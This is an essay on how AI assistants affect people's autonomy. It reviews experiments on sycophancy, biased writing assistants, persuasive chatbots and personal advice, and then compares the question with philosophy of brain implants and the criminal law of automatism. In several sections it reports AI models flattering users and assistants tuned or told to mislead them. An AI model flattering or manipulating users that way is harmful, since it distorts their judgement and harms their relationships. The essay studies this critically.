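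An assistant can also make people less willing to admit they do not know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overruled it more often. Evidently they could still use their own judgement, but the AI's fluent answers had made them less inclined to use it.

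In other studies, researchers told AI systems to change people's minds on public questions. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots weakened belief in conspiracy theories, shifted political opinions as much as expert consultants did, and argued for both true and false claims more effectively than ordinary people. Comparable studies typically find shifts of about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 33 points in the first student experiment. An assistant told to persuade most resembles the supplier-tuned one in Maya's case.

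According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This suggests that people can weigh an AI's reasons, but that ability protects them less when a model gives good-sounding reasons for a false answer, as GPT-4.5 did with the students.

### What people value

Values are harder to test than beliefs because they can't be checked against a correct answer. The closest experimental evidence concerns people's attitudes to public issues and their judgements of their own conduct.

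Writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence can influence what people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted the opinions they expressed. People might write something they do not believe because the words are already on the screen, so researchers also need to ask what they think afterwards.

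Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested biased AI writing assistants in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. According to the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the attitudes people reported in a survey after writing moved towards the AI's position. Most of them did not notice the bias or its influence on them.

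PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions shifted people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them while composing a paragraph was apparently enough. This had more effect than reading the same material as a fixed list. Warning people about the bias in the suggestions did not reduce the shift.

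This evidence is closer to the influence that worries philosophers than the student experiments are, because the writers had not asked for advice and mostly did not know they were receiving any. But attitudes to the death penalty combine beliefs about its effects with views about justice. A half-point shift in a survey right after the task could reflect a change in either, and we can't tell whether it lasted until the next day.

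In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how people judge their own conduct. They first tested 11 AI models for sycophancy and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In cases where readers had voted against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

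The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people had an eight-exchange discussion about a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either flattered them or did not.

In the live conversations, people who were flattered rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who were not. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, up to two points for being in the right and 1.3 points for willingness to repair.

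In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply, but this made no significant difference to the effects. The same flattery from a friend might therefore do as much harm, though the AI models flattered far more readily than people did. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues noted that the flattering model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view.

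Both groups in the live experiment talked to an AI, with no comparison group that thought the conflict over alone, so part of the gap may have arisen because the non-flattering model made people more self-critical. Some of the people who felt more in the right may also have been in the right, since nobody judged their real conflicts independently. The experiment measured willingness to apologise, but not whether people later did. Still, participants were randomly assigned to the two models, so flattery affected how they judged themselves.

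Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared. It also argues that removing sycophancy would not be enough, because many users hand over their judgement even when the model does not flatter them.

### What people do

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Weeks later, the researchers asked participants what they had done.

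Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low, and 62% followed it even on problems they described as very severe.

These percentages probably overstate the model's influence. People reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Much advice is also about things people already meant to do, such as getting more exercise. People's intention at the end of the conversation strongly predicted whether they followed the advice. The control group's figure suggests people readily act on a chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies too. Nobody received the same advice from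 a person, so the trial does not show that people defer to AI more than they would to a friend.

Flattery may have made people more likely to follow the advice. Overall sycophancy did not predict who would follow it, but people followed it more often after conversations with more flattery or more validation-seeking. The researchers found this link only when they searched the data afterwards, and they had not varied flattery experimentally. Another possible explanation is that people who want approval are more willing to take advice.

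The advice did not make people happier than talking about hobbies did. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. The trial did not include a group that had no conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that short chatbot conversations on emotional topics improved people's mood more than writing about the same topics in a journal. That study measured happiness only in the moment, so it does not conflict with the lack of a lasting benefit in the British trial.

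Assistants also affect how people come across to others. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI, and described what they thought the writers were like. With AI help, writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged.

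The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after the researchers had pointed the distortions out. If endorsement is the test of authenticity, the text might count as their own even though it misrepresented them. A simpler explanation is that they cared more about sounding competent than about giving an accurate impression, as people have long done in job applications.

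### When assistance improves decisions

The same power to persuade can correct mistakes. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students talked with an assistant that always argued for the truth about questions they had confidently got wrong. They switched to the correct answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. Chatbots that weaken belief in conspiracy theories also leave people better informed. *Who's in Charge?* counts false beliefs as disempowering, so by its standard these conversations gave people more control over their lives.

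Whether users gain on balance depends on how often the assistant is right and whether they can tell when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues forced their assistants to be wrong far more often than a commercial model usually is, so their results show how far people will follow bad advice, not how often they receive it. In the British trial, expert-trained software and a later manual review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the model's messages, and the researchers had blocked those messages. But the participants were not in crisis, and each had a single conversation.

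AI advice can also compare well with advice from other sources. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared AI answers to questions about well-being with the most popular answers on Reddit. Across two studies, the 210 participants ranked the AI answers higher overall and judged them warmer and more effective. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

Expert approval of an answer does not show that the person who asked would make a better decision after reading it. To test whether assistants improve personal decisions, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant, a human adviser, ordinary web search or no help, and compare their choices months later. The British trial came closest to this design, but both groups used a chatbot and the trial ended after three weeks.

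## When does influence from an AI assistant undermine agency?

Conversations with AI assistants can change what people believe and do. Good advice can too, so a changed decision does not show that someone has lost control of it. A conversation almost never takes away agency, the capacity to form intentions and act on them. Maya still had that capacity when she sent the letter accusing her business partner. Assistants threaten autonomy more than agency. An assistant undermines a user's autonomy when something other than the quality of the reasons determines what the user reads, and the user has no practical way to notice or correct this. Agency is at risk only over a much longer period, if users hand over so many decisions that they lose the ability to make them.

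### Are words less dangerous than electric current?

What philosophers learned from deep brain stimulation may not apply to conversation with an AI assistant at all. A doctor can make a patient manic by turning up the current in her brain implant, without telling her anything. An AI assistant can influence a user only through words, and the user can doubt them, ask for a source or show them to a friend.

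Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think the difference between direct and indirect influence matters morally. They argue that direct interventions in the brain bypass people's psychological capacities, so people have less control over the resulting mental states, which also reflect less of who they are. *Why Means Matter* defends the distinction without assuming that the mind is separate from the brain. It defines indirect influences as stimuli perceived through the senses. Direct influences reach the brain by another route, and people usually cannot resist or control them. The chapter concludes that the law should prohibit direct interventions made without consent, with few exceptions, and should presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech. Maya's conversations would then be presumed permissible, even if the supplier had tuned the assistant.

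The philosopher Neil Levy disagrees, and in an Oxford seminar he defended a parity principle, which holds that how someone intervenes in a mind makes no moral difference, only how the intervention affects the person. A sedative acts directly on a panicking woman's brain, but it may calm her enough to think clearly. A caller pretending to be from her bank influences her indirectly, through speech, and may frighten her into transferring her savings without thinking. Levy adds that indirect influences now threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction is not even a useful rule of thumb.

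Indirect influences such as advertising are more common than direct ones such as brain stimulation, but that does not show that a single conversation is as hard to resist as a single burst of current. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* rejects a version of Levy's principle that relies on the extended mind thesis, and accepts another only after substantial changes. But the debate on nudges also challenges the distinction between direct and indirect influence. Some philosophers argue that nudges can treat people as rational, because they need not exploit or weaken anyone's reasoning. *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (2022) argues that the same defence would apply to some brain interventions carried out without consent.

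Douglas (2026) argues in *Protecting Minds* that everyone has a right against mental interference, which protects people from some actions that change their minds through processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. Altering someone's brain without consent is the most obvious violation. But influences that reach people through their senses can also violate the right, including subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised prizes in computer games that condition players to keep playing.

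Sensitivity to reasons is a better test than the route into the brain, but it is incomplete for conversation. The students who accepted false answers from GPT-4.5 were responding to what looked like good reasons. The fault was in the researchers' instructions to the model. Influence can therefore be insensitive to reasons either in how it acts on the user's mind, as with an electric current, or in the process that selects what she reads. If we look only at the user's mind, we will approve of many conversations that mislead people. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* sets an even narrower test, since it counts bypassing as a threat only when it reliably alienates people from their own mental states. That test could miss Maya's case, because she may not have felt at all alienated from her distrust.

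### How can words get around reasoning?

An assistant can mislead someone by leaving things out. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that her partner is stealing. She then finds five odd receipts, each twice as likely to turn up if he is a thief as if he is honest. If the receipts are independent, she should now be about 78% sure. But if he has good explanations for three of them, those three are not evidence either way, and she should be only about 31% sure. The assistant can leave her at 78% without saying anything false if it discusses the receipts but never asks what he said about them.

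The assistant's agreement can make this worse. The assistant has only the information Maya gave it, so if she treats its agreement as a second opinion, she counts her own evidence twice. If she gives it as much weight as another receipt, she becomes 88% sure.

People also judge advice by how sure the adviser sounds. This works reasonably well with a friend who hesitates when she is guessing. An assistant can sound equally sure about a tax deadline and a stranger's motives, so its tone is a poor guide to what it knows. Its wording can also change how an option looks. Moving the shop's money to Maya's own account sounds prudent if the assistant calls it "protecting the business" and hostile if it calls it "emptying the account before her partner can answer."

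Flattery can make a user less inclined to check what an assistant tells her. Kiener and Douglas describe a similar effect in an imagined patient, Robert, whose implant treats his bipolar disorder. Whenever he feels anxious about accepting a stressful job far from his family and therapist, the implant calms him, and he takes the job without appreciating the risks. An assistant that reassured a user each time she voiced a doubt could have much the same effect, even though she could read and question every word.

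All of this can happen gradually. Over six weeks, each reply might strengthen Maya's suspicion so slightly that nobody reading it would object. This is much harder to notice than sudden mania after a change of settings.

How serious the interference is may also depend on which belief changes. In a blog post about the book, Douglas suggests that a mental state can be important because many others depend on it, or because the person cares about it. Trust in a business partner is important in both ways. Douglas is unsure whether indirect effects count too, such as whether secretly giving a gloomy man a mood-lifting drug is a worse interference if his better mood leads to a passion for model trains.

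### What makes influence manipulative?

Autonomy requires freedom from manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. A popular view is that it must be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulation by language models, says manipulation is most dangerous when people don't fully realise how or why it shapes their judgement.

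Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people can often see it. House buyers may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of cookies, and subscribers may know that a company deliberately made cancelling tiresome. Klenk also worries that this view makes victims responsible for spotting tricks. The experiments with biased writing assistants support that worry, since warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect.

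Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason. But people can reason throughout and still be manipulated through charm or peer pressure. Klenk points out that this view would also count too much as manipulation, because we accept much of what other people tell us without conscious deliberation.

The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on intent. As Klenk explains his view, a manipulator intends to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as belief in a lie or guilt over nothing. This covers a scammer who texts a mother pretending to be her son, and also the supplier who tuned Maya's assistant, if the supplier meant to mislead her. It does not cover flattery that nobody intended. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also excludes unintended flattery, because it defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity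 to reason.

Klenk prefers to define manipulation in terms of indifference. On this view, people manipulate someone when they choose a means of influence because it works, not because it reveals reasons to that person. A website owner might let software test several designs and keep whichever sells most. If the winning design tricks or pressures customers, the owner has manipulated them without intending to. The definition can also apply to a system that has no intentions, if we ask what function its influence serves.

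This view best explains what is wrong with unintended flattery, since training on people's preferences can make an answer more likely merely because people enjoyed it. Such training already partly optimises chatbots for their effect on users, which Klenk treated as a future possibility. But people also prefer clear and accurate answers, so the training is not wholly indifferent to reasons. It encourages manipulation only to the extent that it rewards pleasing answers over informative ones.

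Klenk's definition may be too broad. Klenk does not regard dressing up for a job interview as manipulation, yet an applicant chooses the suit for its effect, not to give the employer a reason. Similarly, a doctor may speak softly just to calm a frightened patient. Indifference to reasons seems to undermine autonomy mainly when it distorts the evidence or options a decision depends on, as when an assistant does not mention innocent explanations. The doctor's tone does not distort either.

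### Whose intention is it, and whose act?

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could attribute an intention to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. These methods can give different answers. The developers of the assistant that flattered Maya wanted satisfied users, not false accusations, but they could have foreseen that it would agree with some people who were wrong. If we call every foreseeable effect an intention, we can't distinguish carelessness from malice. It is clearer to say that both flattery and deliberate tuning reduced Maya's autonomy, and that the supplier's intention affects how blameworthy it is.

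The assistant itself might be the manipulator. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, ask a similar question about adaptive implants. They imagine a patient with depression who agrees to an implant that will stabilise her mood by acting on her serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After months of learning, the implant's software starts to stimulate her dopamine reward circuits. This prevents a depressive episode but makes her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Her doctor did not choose this treatment, and the designer no longer controlled what the software did.

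If the implant is a separate agent, it may have violated her rights because she had not consented to this treatment, just as a surgeon with permission to remove a cyst may not perform a second operation without consent. If the implant has become part of her own agency, the euphoria no more violates her rights than a memory that came to mind unprompted would. Tesink and colleagues also consider a hybrid view, on which patient and implant sometimes act as one agent and sometimes separately. The implant could then violate her rights only when they acted separately, but it might be hard to tell when they did.

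Tesink and colleagues assume that a device is an agent in a minimal sense if it operates without another agent's control, interacts with its surroundings and adapts. It need not be conscious or capable of deserving blame. They acknowledge that many philosophers require more. An AI assistant could meet the minimal standard. It is easier to separate from its user than an implant is, because its words reach her from outside and she can reject them. Joint drafting comes closest to hybrid agency, but people who act together normally know each other's intentions. Maya could tell the assistant what she wanted the letter to achieve, but she could not know what the supplier wanted.

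Calling the assistant an agent changes little in Maya's case, because the assistant cannot compensate her partner and, in the tuned variant, the supplier chose where to push her. The point about consent is more useful, because Maya agreed to use an assistant and the patient agreed to have an implant, but neither agreed to everything the technology might later do.

### Three conditions of autonomy

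Danaher's essay for the IEET applies Raz's three conditions of autonomy (rationality, adequate options and independence) to brain implants. Danaher thought that an advisory implant was unlikely to damage patients' rationality unless it malfunctioned, and that specific advice would narrow their options only slightly. The implant might even make patients more independent, as it did for one with epilepsy who no longer relied so much on family when going out. But advice could become coercive if, for example, an insurer refused to cover patients who ignored it.

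Danaher's reassurance about rationality does not extend to AI assistants, because their output, unlike a seizure warning, can include misleading arguments. The table applies Raz's conditions to the three variants of Maya's case.

| Condition | Assistant offered both sides | Assistant flattered her | Supplier tuned the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Supported, though she reasoned badly | Weakened by one-sided confirmation | Weakened by one-sided advice |
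| Adequate options | Widened by the suggestion to check the books | Still available, but easier to overlook | Still available, but hidden behind the transfer |
| Independence | Intact | Reduced, if manipulation needs no intention | Lost for the decision to move the money |

In every variant, Maya had the option of asking her partner about the receipts, but people can choose only among the options they think of. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) warn of a tunnel vision in which users believe that a system's output covers every option available to them.

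When the assistant offered both sides, Maya decided autonomously, because autonomy includes the freedom to reason badly. With the tuned assistant, her decision to move the money was not autonomous. Whether her decision to send the letter was autonomous is less clear, since the supplier wanted the transfer but may have had no interest in the accusation. Flattery reduced her autonomy without removing it, because she could still have asked the assistant to argue her partner's side, and nobody had designed it to avoid doing so.

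### Deference and surrender

Relying on someone else's judgement need not reduce autonomy. A woman who takes the blood pressure tablets her doctor prescribes may think about them far less than Maya thought about her partner, and still be more in control of her decision. She has good reason to trust this doctor on this subject, and if the tablets made her feel faint, she would go back or see someone else. She still judges whom to trust, on what and for how long. A person surrenders her judgement when she stops making these judgements and follows the advice whatever happens.

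Subías-Beltrán and colleagues want us to be able to decide when we give up autonomy and in what form. They call over-reliance "forced" when people must use a system to avoid social exclusion, and "passive" when overconfidence or weariness leads them to stop acting independently. They cite an experiment in which people trusted robots too much during an emergency evacuation.

We cannot tell from how often someone follows advice whether she has surrendered her judgement. A driver may always follow a map app because it is nearly always right, and she soon finds out when it is wrong. A woman who asks an assistant whether her husband still loves her may never find out if its answer is wrong, and the assistant has only her account of him to go on. It would be hard to justify trusting its answer the way she trusts her doctor's, even if she did so only once.

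A user can defer to an assistant without an explanation of every piece of advice. Kiener and Douglas imagine a scientist with epilepsy whose implant warns her before it prevents a seizure. The warnings make her so anxious that she switches them off. She no longer knows when the implant acts, but she still knows what it does in general. They call this general knowledge type transparency, and knowledge of each separate intervention token transparency. Similarly, a user needs to know whether an assistant's supplier earns a fee when she follows its advice, but not why the assistant chose each sentence. Without knowing about any such fee, Maya could not sensibly decide how far to trust the assistant.

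Surrender to an assistant could eventually threaten agency itself. A man who has let an assistant handle every difficult conversation for ten years might no longer be able to work out what he wants to say. Danaher finds dependence on Google Maps only occasionally troubling and compares it with dependence on an advisory implant. But losing the ability to talk to one's family is a greater loss than losing one's sense of direction. The British trial of personal advice was much too short to show whether people lose that ability.

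### Other people influence us too

AI assistants often help people do more. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can use one to find out what an eviction notice means and reply before the deadline. She has more options and can plan better.

Even influence that is hard to resist can help. Kiener and Douglas imagine Alex, a student whose implant makes him feel tired when more studying might cause a seizure. He finds the urge to rest hard to resist, but he has fewer seizures and more control over his life. Someone might likewise ask an assistant to badger him whenever he mentions gambling. His consent matters. Pugh and colleagues imagine Betty, who no longer wants the brain stimulation that treats her anorexia, and whose parents consider taking control of it. Her parents might restore some of her capacities, but only by overriding her decision.

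Comparing users of AI assistants with people free of all outside influence would also be a mistake, because no such people exist. Schiller and colleagues argue that parents, friends, coworkers and technology make us who we are. They recall Plato's story of King Thamus, who feared that writing would make people depend on reminders instead of their own memories, though hardly anyone now thinks of writing as a threat to humanity.

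Someone might therefore say that the assistant merely replaced another influence, such as a suspicious sister Maya would otherwise have consulted. Philosophers have defended nudges in the same way. Douglas argues in *The Mere Substitution Defence of nudging works for neurointerventions too* that if this defence works, it also excuses a drug intervention that seems clearly wrong. By similar reasoning, a man who slipped a stimulant into a colleague's tea could excuse himself by pointing out that tea already contains one.

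Familiar influences can undermine autonomy too. A friend who flatters Maya to borrow money manipulates her as much as a tuned assistant would. Upbringing is easier to defend, because children need values and abilities from other people before they can reason about their own. Advertising is more like the tuned assistant, but most viewers know an advertiser wants to sell them something, and a poster cannot adapt to their objections.

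An AI assistant also differs from a biased friend in how many people it reaches and what it can learn. Its supplier can push millions of users in the same direction. Schiller and colleagues note that a human assistant has her own position and context, but an AI assistant has only the user's. Maya's sister might have suspected the partner just as quickly, but Maya would have known about her sister's grudges, and her sister could have met him and changed her mind.

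## When does the law treat an act as involuntary?

An AI assistant can undermine a person's autonomy while she keeps full control of her body, and criminal law treats what she then does as voluntary. Conduct counts as involuntary only if the person has almost no control over it, as during a convulsion or sleepwalking. A brain implant that jerked someone's arm might meet this standard. An implant that gave her an urge probably would not, and an assistant that talked her into something almost never could. Judges developed most of the rules in cases about drivers, diabetics and sleepwalkers, so we have to apply them to implants and assistants by analogy.

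### The voluntary act requirement

Most crimes consist of a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, and the act must be voluntary. A woman who leaves a restaurant with someone else's coat, thinking it is hers, acts voluntarily but does not intend to steal. If she knocks over a waiter during an epileptic seizure, she does not act voluntarily.

The difference between an involuntary act and an unintended one matters most for offences that require no intent. Lord Denning gave the example of dangerous driving in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. A driver cannot defend himself by saying he did not mean to drive dangerously, but he may have a defence if he was unconscious. A British minister made the same distinction in Parallel Parliament's *Automatism as a Legal Defence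 Debate* (2019), saying that automatism is "more than not intending something to happen".

American law has a similar requirement. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, says that nobody is guilty of an offence unless their conduct "includes a voluntary act" or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. Section 2.01 lists four things that are not voluntary acts:

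- a reflex or convulsion
- a bodily movement during unconsciousness or sleep
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion
- any other bodily movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual"

The last phrase means that habitual acts count as voluntary. A smoker who lights a cigarette without noticing has still acted voluntarily, and so has someone who clicks "send" out of habit on every letter an AI assistant drafts.

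*While You Were Sleeping or Addicted* (Grant, 2000) quotes the official reasons for the voluntary act requirement. The threat of punishment cannot deter a convulsion, and people would feel less secure if a court could convict them for one. Someone whose involuntary movements endanger others may need treatment or even confinement, but that is a matter for public health.

### How much control must a person lose?

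In December 1960 George Bratty strangled Josephine Fitzsimmons with her stocking. He told the police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. His lawyers suggested he had been having an epileptic seizure and asked the jury to acquit him because he had acted automatically. Failing that, they asked for a verdict of manslaughter or insanity. The judge let the jury consider insanity but not automatism, and it convicted Bratty of murder.

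The House of Lords upheld the conviction. The only suggested cause of an involuntary act was epilepsy, which the law classed as a disease of the mind. Once the jury had rejected insanity, no other evidence supported automatism.

Lord Denning described an involuntary act as one done by the muscles "without any control by the mind", such as a spasm, or one done by a person who is not conscious of what he is doing, such as a sleepwalker. He added that an act is not involuntary merely because the person cannot remember it, did not intend it, did not foresee its consequences or could not control an impulse. A murderer who knew what he was doing cannot win a full acquittal by saying "I couldn't help myself", though in some places he may have a partial defence.

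The driver attacked by bees comes from *Hill v Baxter* (1958), in which Lord Goddard used him as an example of someone who is not really driving. The accused in that case had driven a considerable distance before crashing and said he remembered almost nothing of the journey. The magistrates accepted that an unknown illness had overcome him and acquitted him of dangerous driving. The High Court allowed the prosecution's appeal because he had no evidence of such an illness and might have fallen asleep. The magistrates then convicted him.

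A defendant needs some evidence of automatism, usually medical, before a court will consider it. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was voluntary. Judges are wary of automatism claims because they are easy to make. In *Bratty*, Lord Denning quoted another judge's remark that a blackout is "one of the first refuges of a guilty conscience".

The strictest English ruling concerned a lorry driver who crashed into vehicles on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. According to e-lawresources' *A-G Ref (No 2 of 1992)*, he said the long, straight road had put him into a state of "driving without awareness". The Independent's law report described this as a trance-like state. The jury acquitted him, and the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to settle the law for later cases.

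The Court of Appeal ruled in 1993 that the jury should not have been allowed to consider automatism. Lord Taylor said the defence required "a total destruction of voluntary control" and that partial control was not enough. The driver's own expert had accepted that someone in this state could still steer. An earlier court took a similar view in *Watmore v Jenkins* (1962) and overturned the acquittal of a diabetic who had kept driving for miles with low blood sugar.

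### Automatism or insanity?

In English law, the defence for an involuntary act depends on what the court decides caused it. The ordinary defence of automatism applies if the cause was external, such as a blow to the head. If the cause was internal, such as a disease, the defence is insanity, even if the disease is physical and the attack lasts only a minute. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, sets out the differences between the two defences in *Insanity and Automatism* (2012).

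| | Automatism | Insanity |
|---|---|---|
| What the accused must have lost | All voluntary control | Knowledge of what she was doing, or that it was wrong |
| Who must prove it | The prosecution must disprove it once there is enough evidence to raise it | The accused must show that it is more likely than not |
| Verdict | Not guilty | Not guilty by reason of insanity |
| What the Crown Court can then do | Release her, with few powers to protect the public | Discharge her, order supervision or send her to hospital |

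Judges justified the distinction by the risk of recurrence. A man who hits someone while concussed will probably not do it again, but a man who does so because of a disease might. In *Sullivan* (1983), the accused had kicked an elderly friend during an epileptic seizure. The trial judge ruled that his only defence was insanity. Sullivan pleaded guilty to assault instead, because he preferred a criminal record to being labelled insane and risking detention in hospital. The House of Lords upheld his conviction.

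Diabetes cases show how badly the distinction between external and internal causes can work. Quick, a nurse, attacked a patient after taking insulin and eating too little. The trial judge treated this as insanity and Quick pleaded guilty, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1973. The insulin had come from outside his body, so the jury should have been able to consider automatism. Hennessy took a car and drove it while disqualified after failing to take his insulin. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction in 1989, holding that his high blood sugar came from the disease itself and that his defence was therefore insanity.

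A diabetic can therefore have a better defence if he took his medicine than if he missed it, although either could happen again. The Law Commission quotes an even stranger comparison from the psychiatrist Peter Fenwick, in which the law treats violence caused by too much insulin as automatism if the insulin was injected, but as insanity if it came from a tumour in the pancreas.

Courts also disagree about sleepwalking. In *Burgess* (1991), the English Court of Appeal treated a man who had attacked a woman in his sleep as legally insane, because the cause was internal. Canadian courts acquitted Kenneth Parks, who had driven 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, killed her mother and badly injured her father. The medical witnesses agreed that he had been asleep and had no disease of the mind, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal in 1992. Some sleep experts still doubt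 that he was asleep. *Automatism*, a guide for judges from the Judicial Commission of New South Wales, also lists sleepwalking as an example of sane automatism.

Parks's case shows that conduct can look purposeful and still be involuntary. He drove through several turns, found a knife and used it. The complexity of an act is therefore a poor guide to whether someone controlled it, including when that person is under the influence of drugs.

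In the Scottish case *Ross v HM Advocate* (1991), someone had put LSD and the sedative temazepam into a man's can of beer without his knowledge. Half an hour later he began screaming and attacking people with a knife. A jury convicted him after the judge told it that the drugs were not grounds for acquittal. Five appeal judges quashed the convictions. They held that acquittal on this ground requires a "total alienation of reason" caused by something external that the accused neither brought on himself nor had reason to foresee. A spiked drink that weakens someone's inhibitions but leaves his intent intact does not meet this test.

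### When people are to blame for losing control

In *People v. Decina* (1956), an American case on prior fault, a man who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures drove alone, had a seizure at the wheel and killed four people. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he had chosen to drive. New York's highest court held that these facts supported the charge of criminal negligence, but it upheld an order for a new trial because of a dispute over medical evidence.

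Whether *Decina* involved a voluntary act depends on how far back we look. The driver did not act voluntarily during the seizure, but he did when he got into the car. The *Model Penal Code* lets us count that earlier act because it requires only that the conduct include a voluntary act, not that every part of it be voluntary.

The outcome often depends on what the accused knew. Bailey, a diabetic, hit a man with an iron bar after taking insulin without enough food. The English Court of Appeal said in 1983 that he was not reckless merely because he had failed to eat, since even many diabetics did not know that this could make them lose control. It still upheld his conviction because there was too little evidence that he had lost control. But English courts presume that anyone who takes alcohol or dangerous drugs knows the risk, at least for offences such as manslaughter that do not require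 a specific intention.

Canada's Supreme Court rejected a similar rule in *R. v. Brown* (2022). Matthew Brown drank alcohol and ate magic mushrooms, lost touch with reality, broke into a stranger's house and attacked a woman, leaving her with permanent injuries. Section 33.1 of the Criminal Code prevented people accused of violence from relying on automatism if they had chosen to take the intoxicant. The court struck down the section and restored Brown's acquittal. Under the old section, courts could have convicted people of violence they did not control and had no reason to expect.

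Parliament replaced the section within six weeks. A person can now be guilty of a violent offence committed in a state of extreme intoxication if he fell far below a reasonable person's standard of care when he took the substance. Courts must consider whether he could have foreseen that the substance might make him lose control and hurt someone. This brings Canadian law closer to *Decina*, because taking the substance must itself have been careless.

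In moral theories that trace responsibility to an earlier choice, foresight matters in the same way. In law, however, a prosecutor needs to prove prior fault only when the later act would otherwise be excused. This is unnecessary if the accused was in control throughout.

### A jerk, an urge and a persuasive assistant

Suppose a man is standing on a railway platform when his brain implant malfunctions. A burst of current jerks his arm, and he hits the woman beside him. This is physically plausible, since Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016) note in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics* that electrical stimulation can cause movement. He would have a strong defence to a charge of assault because the movement resembles the spasm in *Bratty* and the convulsion in the *Model Penal Code*.

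The current came from a machine, as Quick's insulin came from a syringe, so the cause looks external, though a prosecutor might object that the implant was inside the man's head. Insanity would also fit badly, because he knew what was happening to his arm and knew that hitting people was wrong.

He could lose the defence if his arm had jerked before and he hit someone while driving against his doctors' instructions. Brown, Moore and colleagues discuss future implants that patients could adjust by thought. A patient who turned up the current to stop a tremor, knowing this might make her arm jerk, would be responsible for that choice.

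An implant that produces an urge is a harder case. Scientific American's *It's Not My Fault, My Brain Implant Made Me Do It* imagines Ms Q, whose implant for Parkinson's disease malfunctions while she is driving. She feels a sudden urge to swerve into a crowded bus stop, does so, and injures several people. She says the bus stop was not there when she acted on the impulse.

Ms Q makes two claims. If she saw the bus stop and swerved because of the urge, current law probably counts her act as voluntary. She turned the wheel herself, and under *Bratty* an uncontrollable impulse does not make an act involuntary. She could not easily plead insanity either, because in England that defence does not cover people who simply cannot resist an impulse.

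Her claim about the bus stop concerns what she knew. If she thought the road was empty, she did not intend to hit anyone, but dangerous driving does not require that intention. She might not have known the nature of her act, which is one of the tests for insanity. But if a court treated the implant as an external cause, the insanity defence would be unavailable, and automatism would fail because she could still steer. The Law Commission has identified this gap, in which someone who keeps some control but does not know what she is doing has no defence if the cause was external, though she could have one if it was internal.

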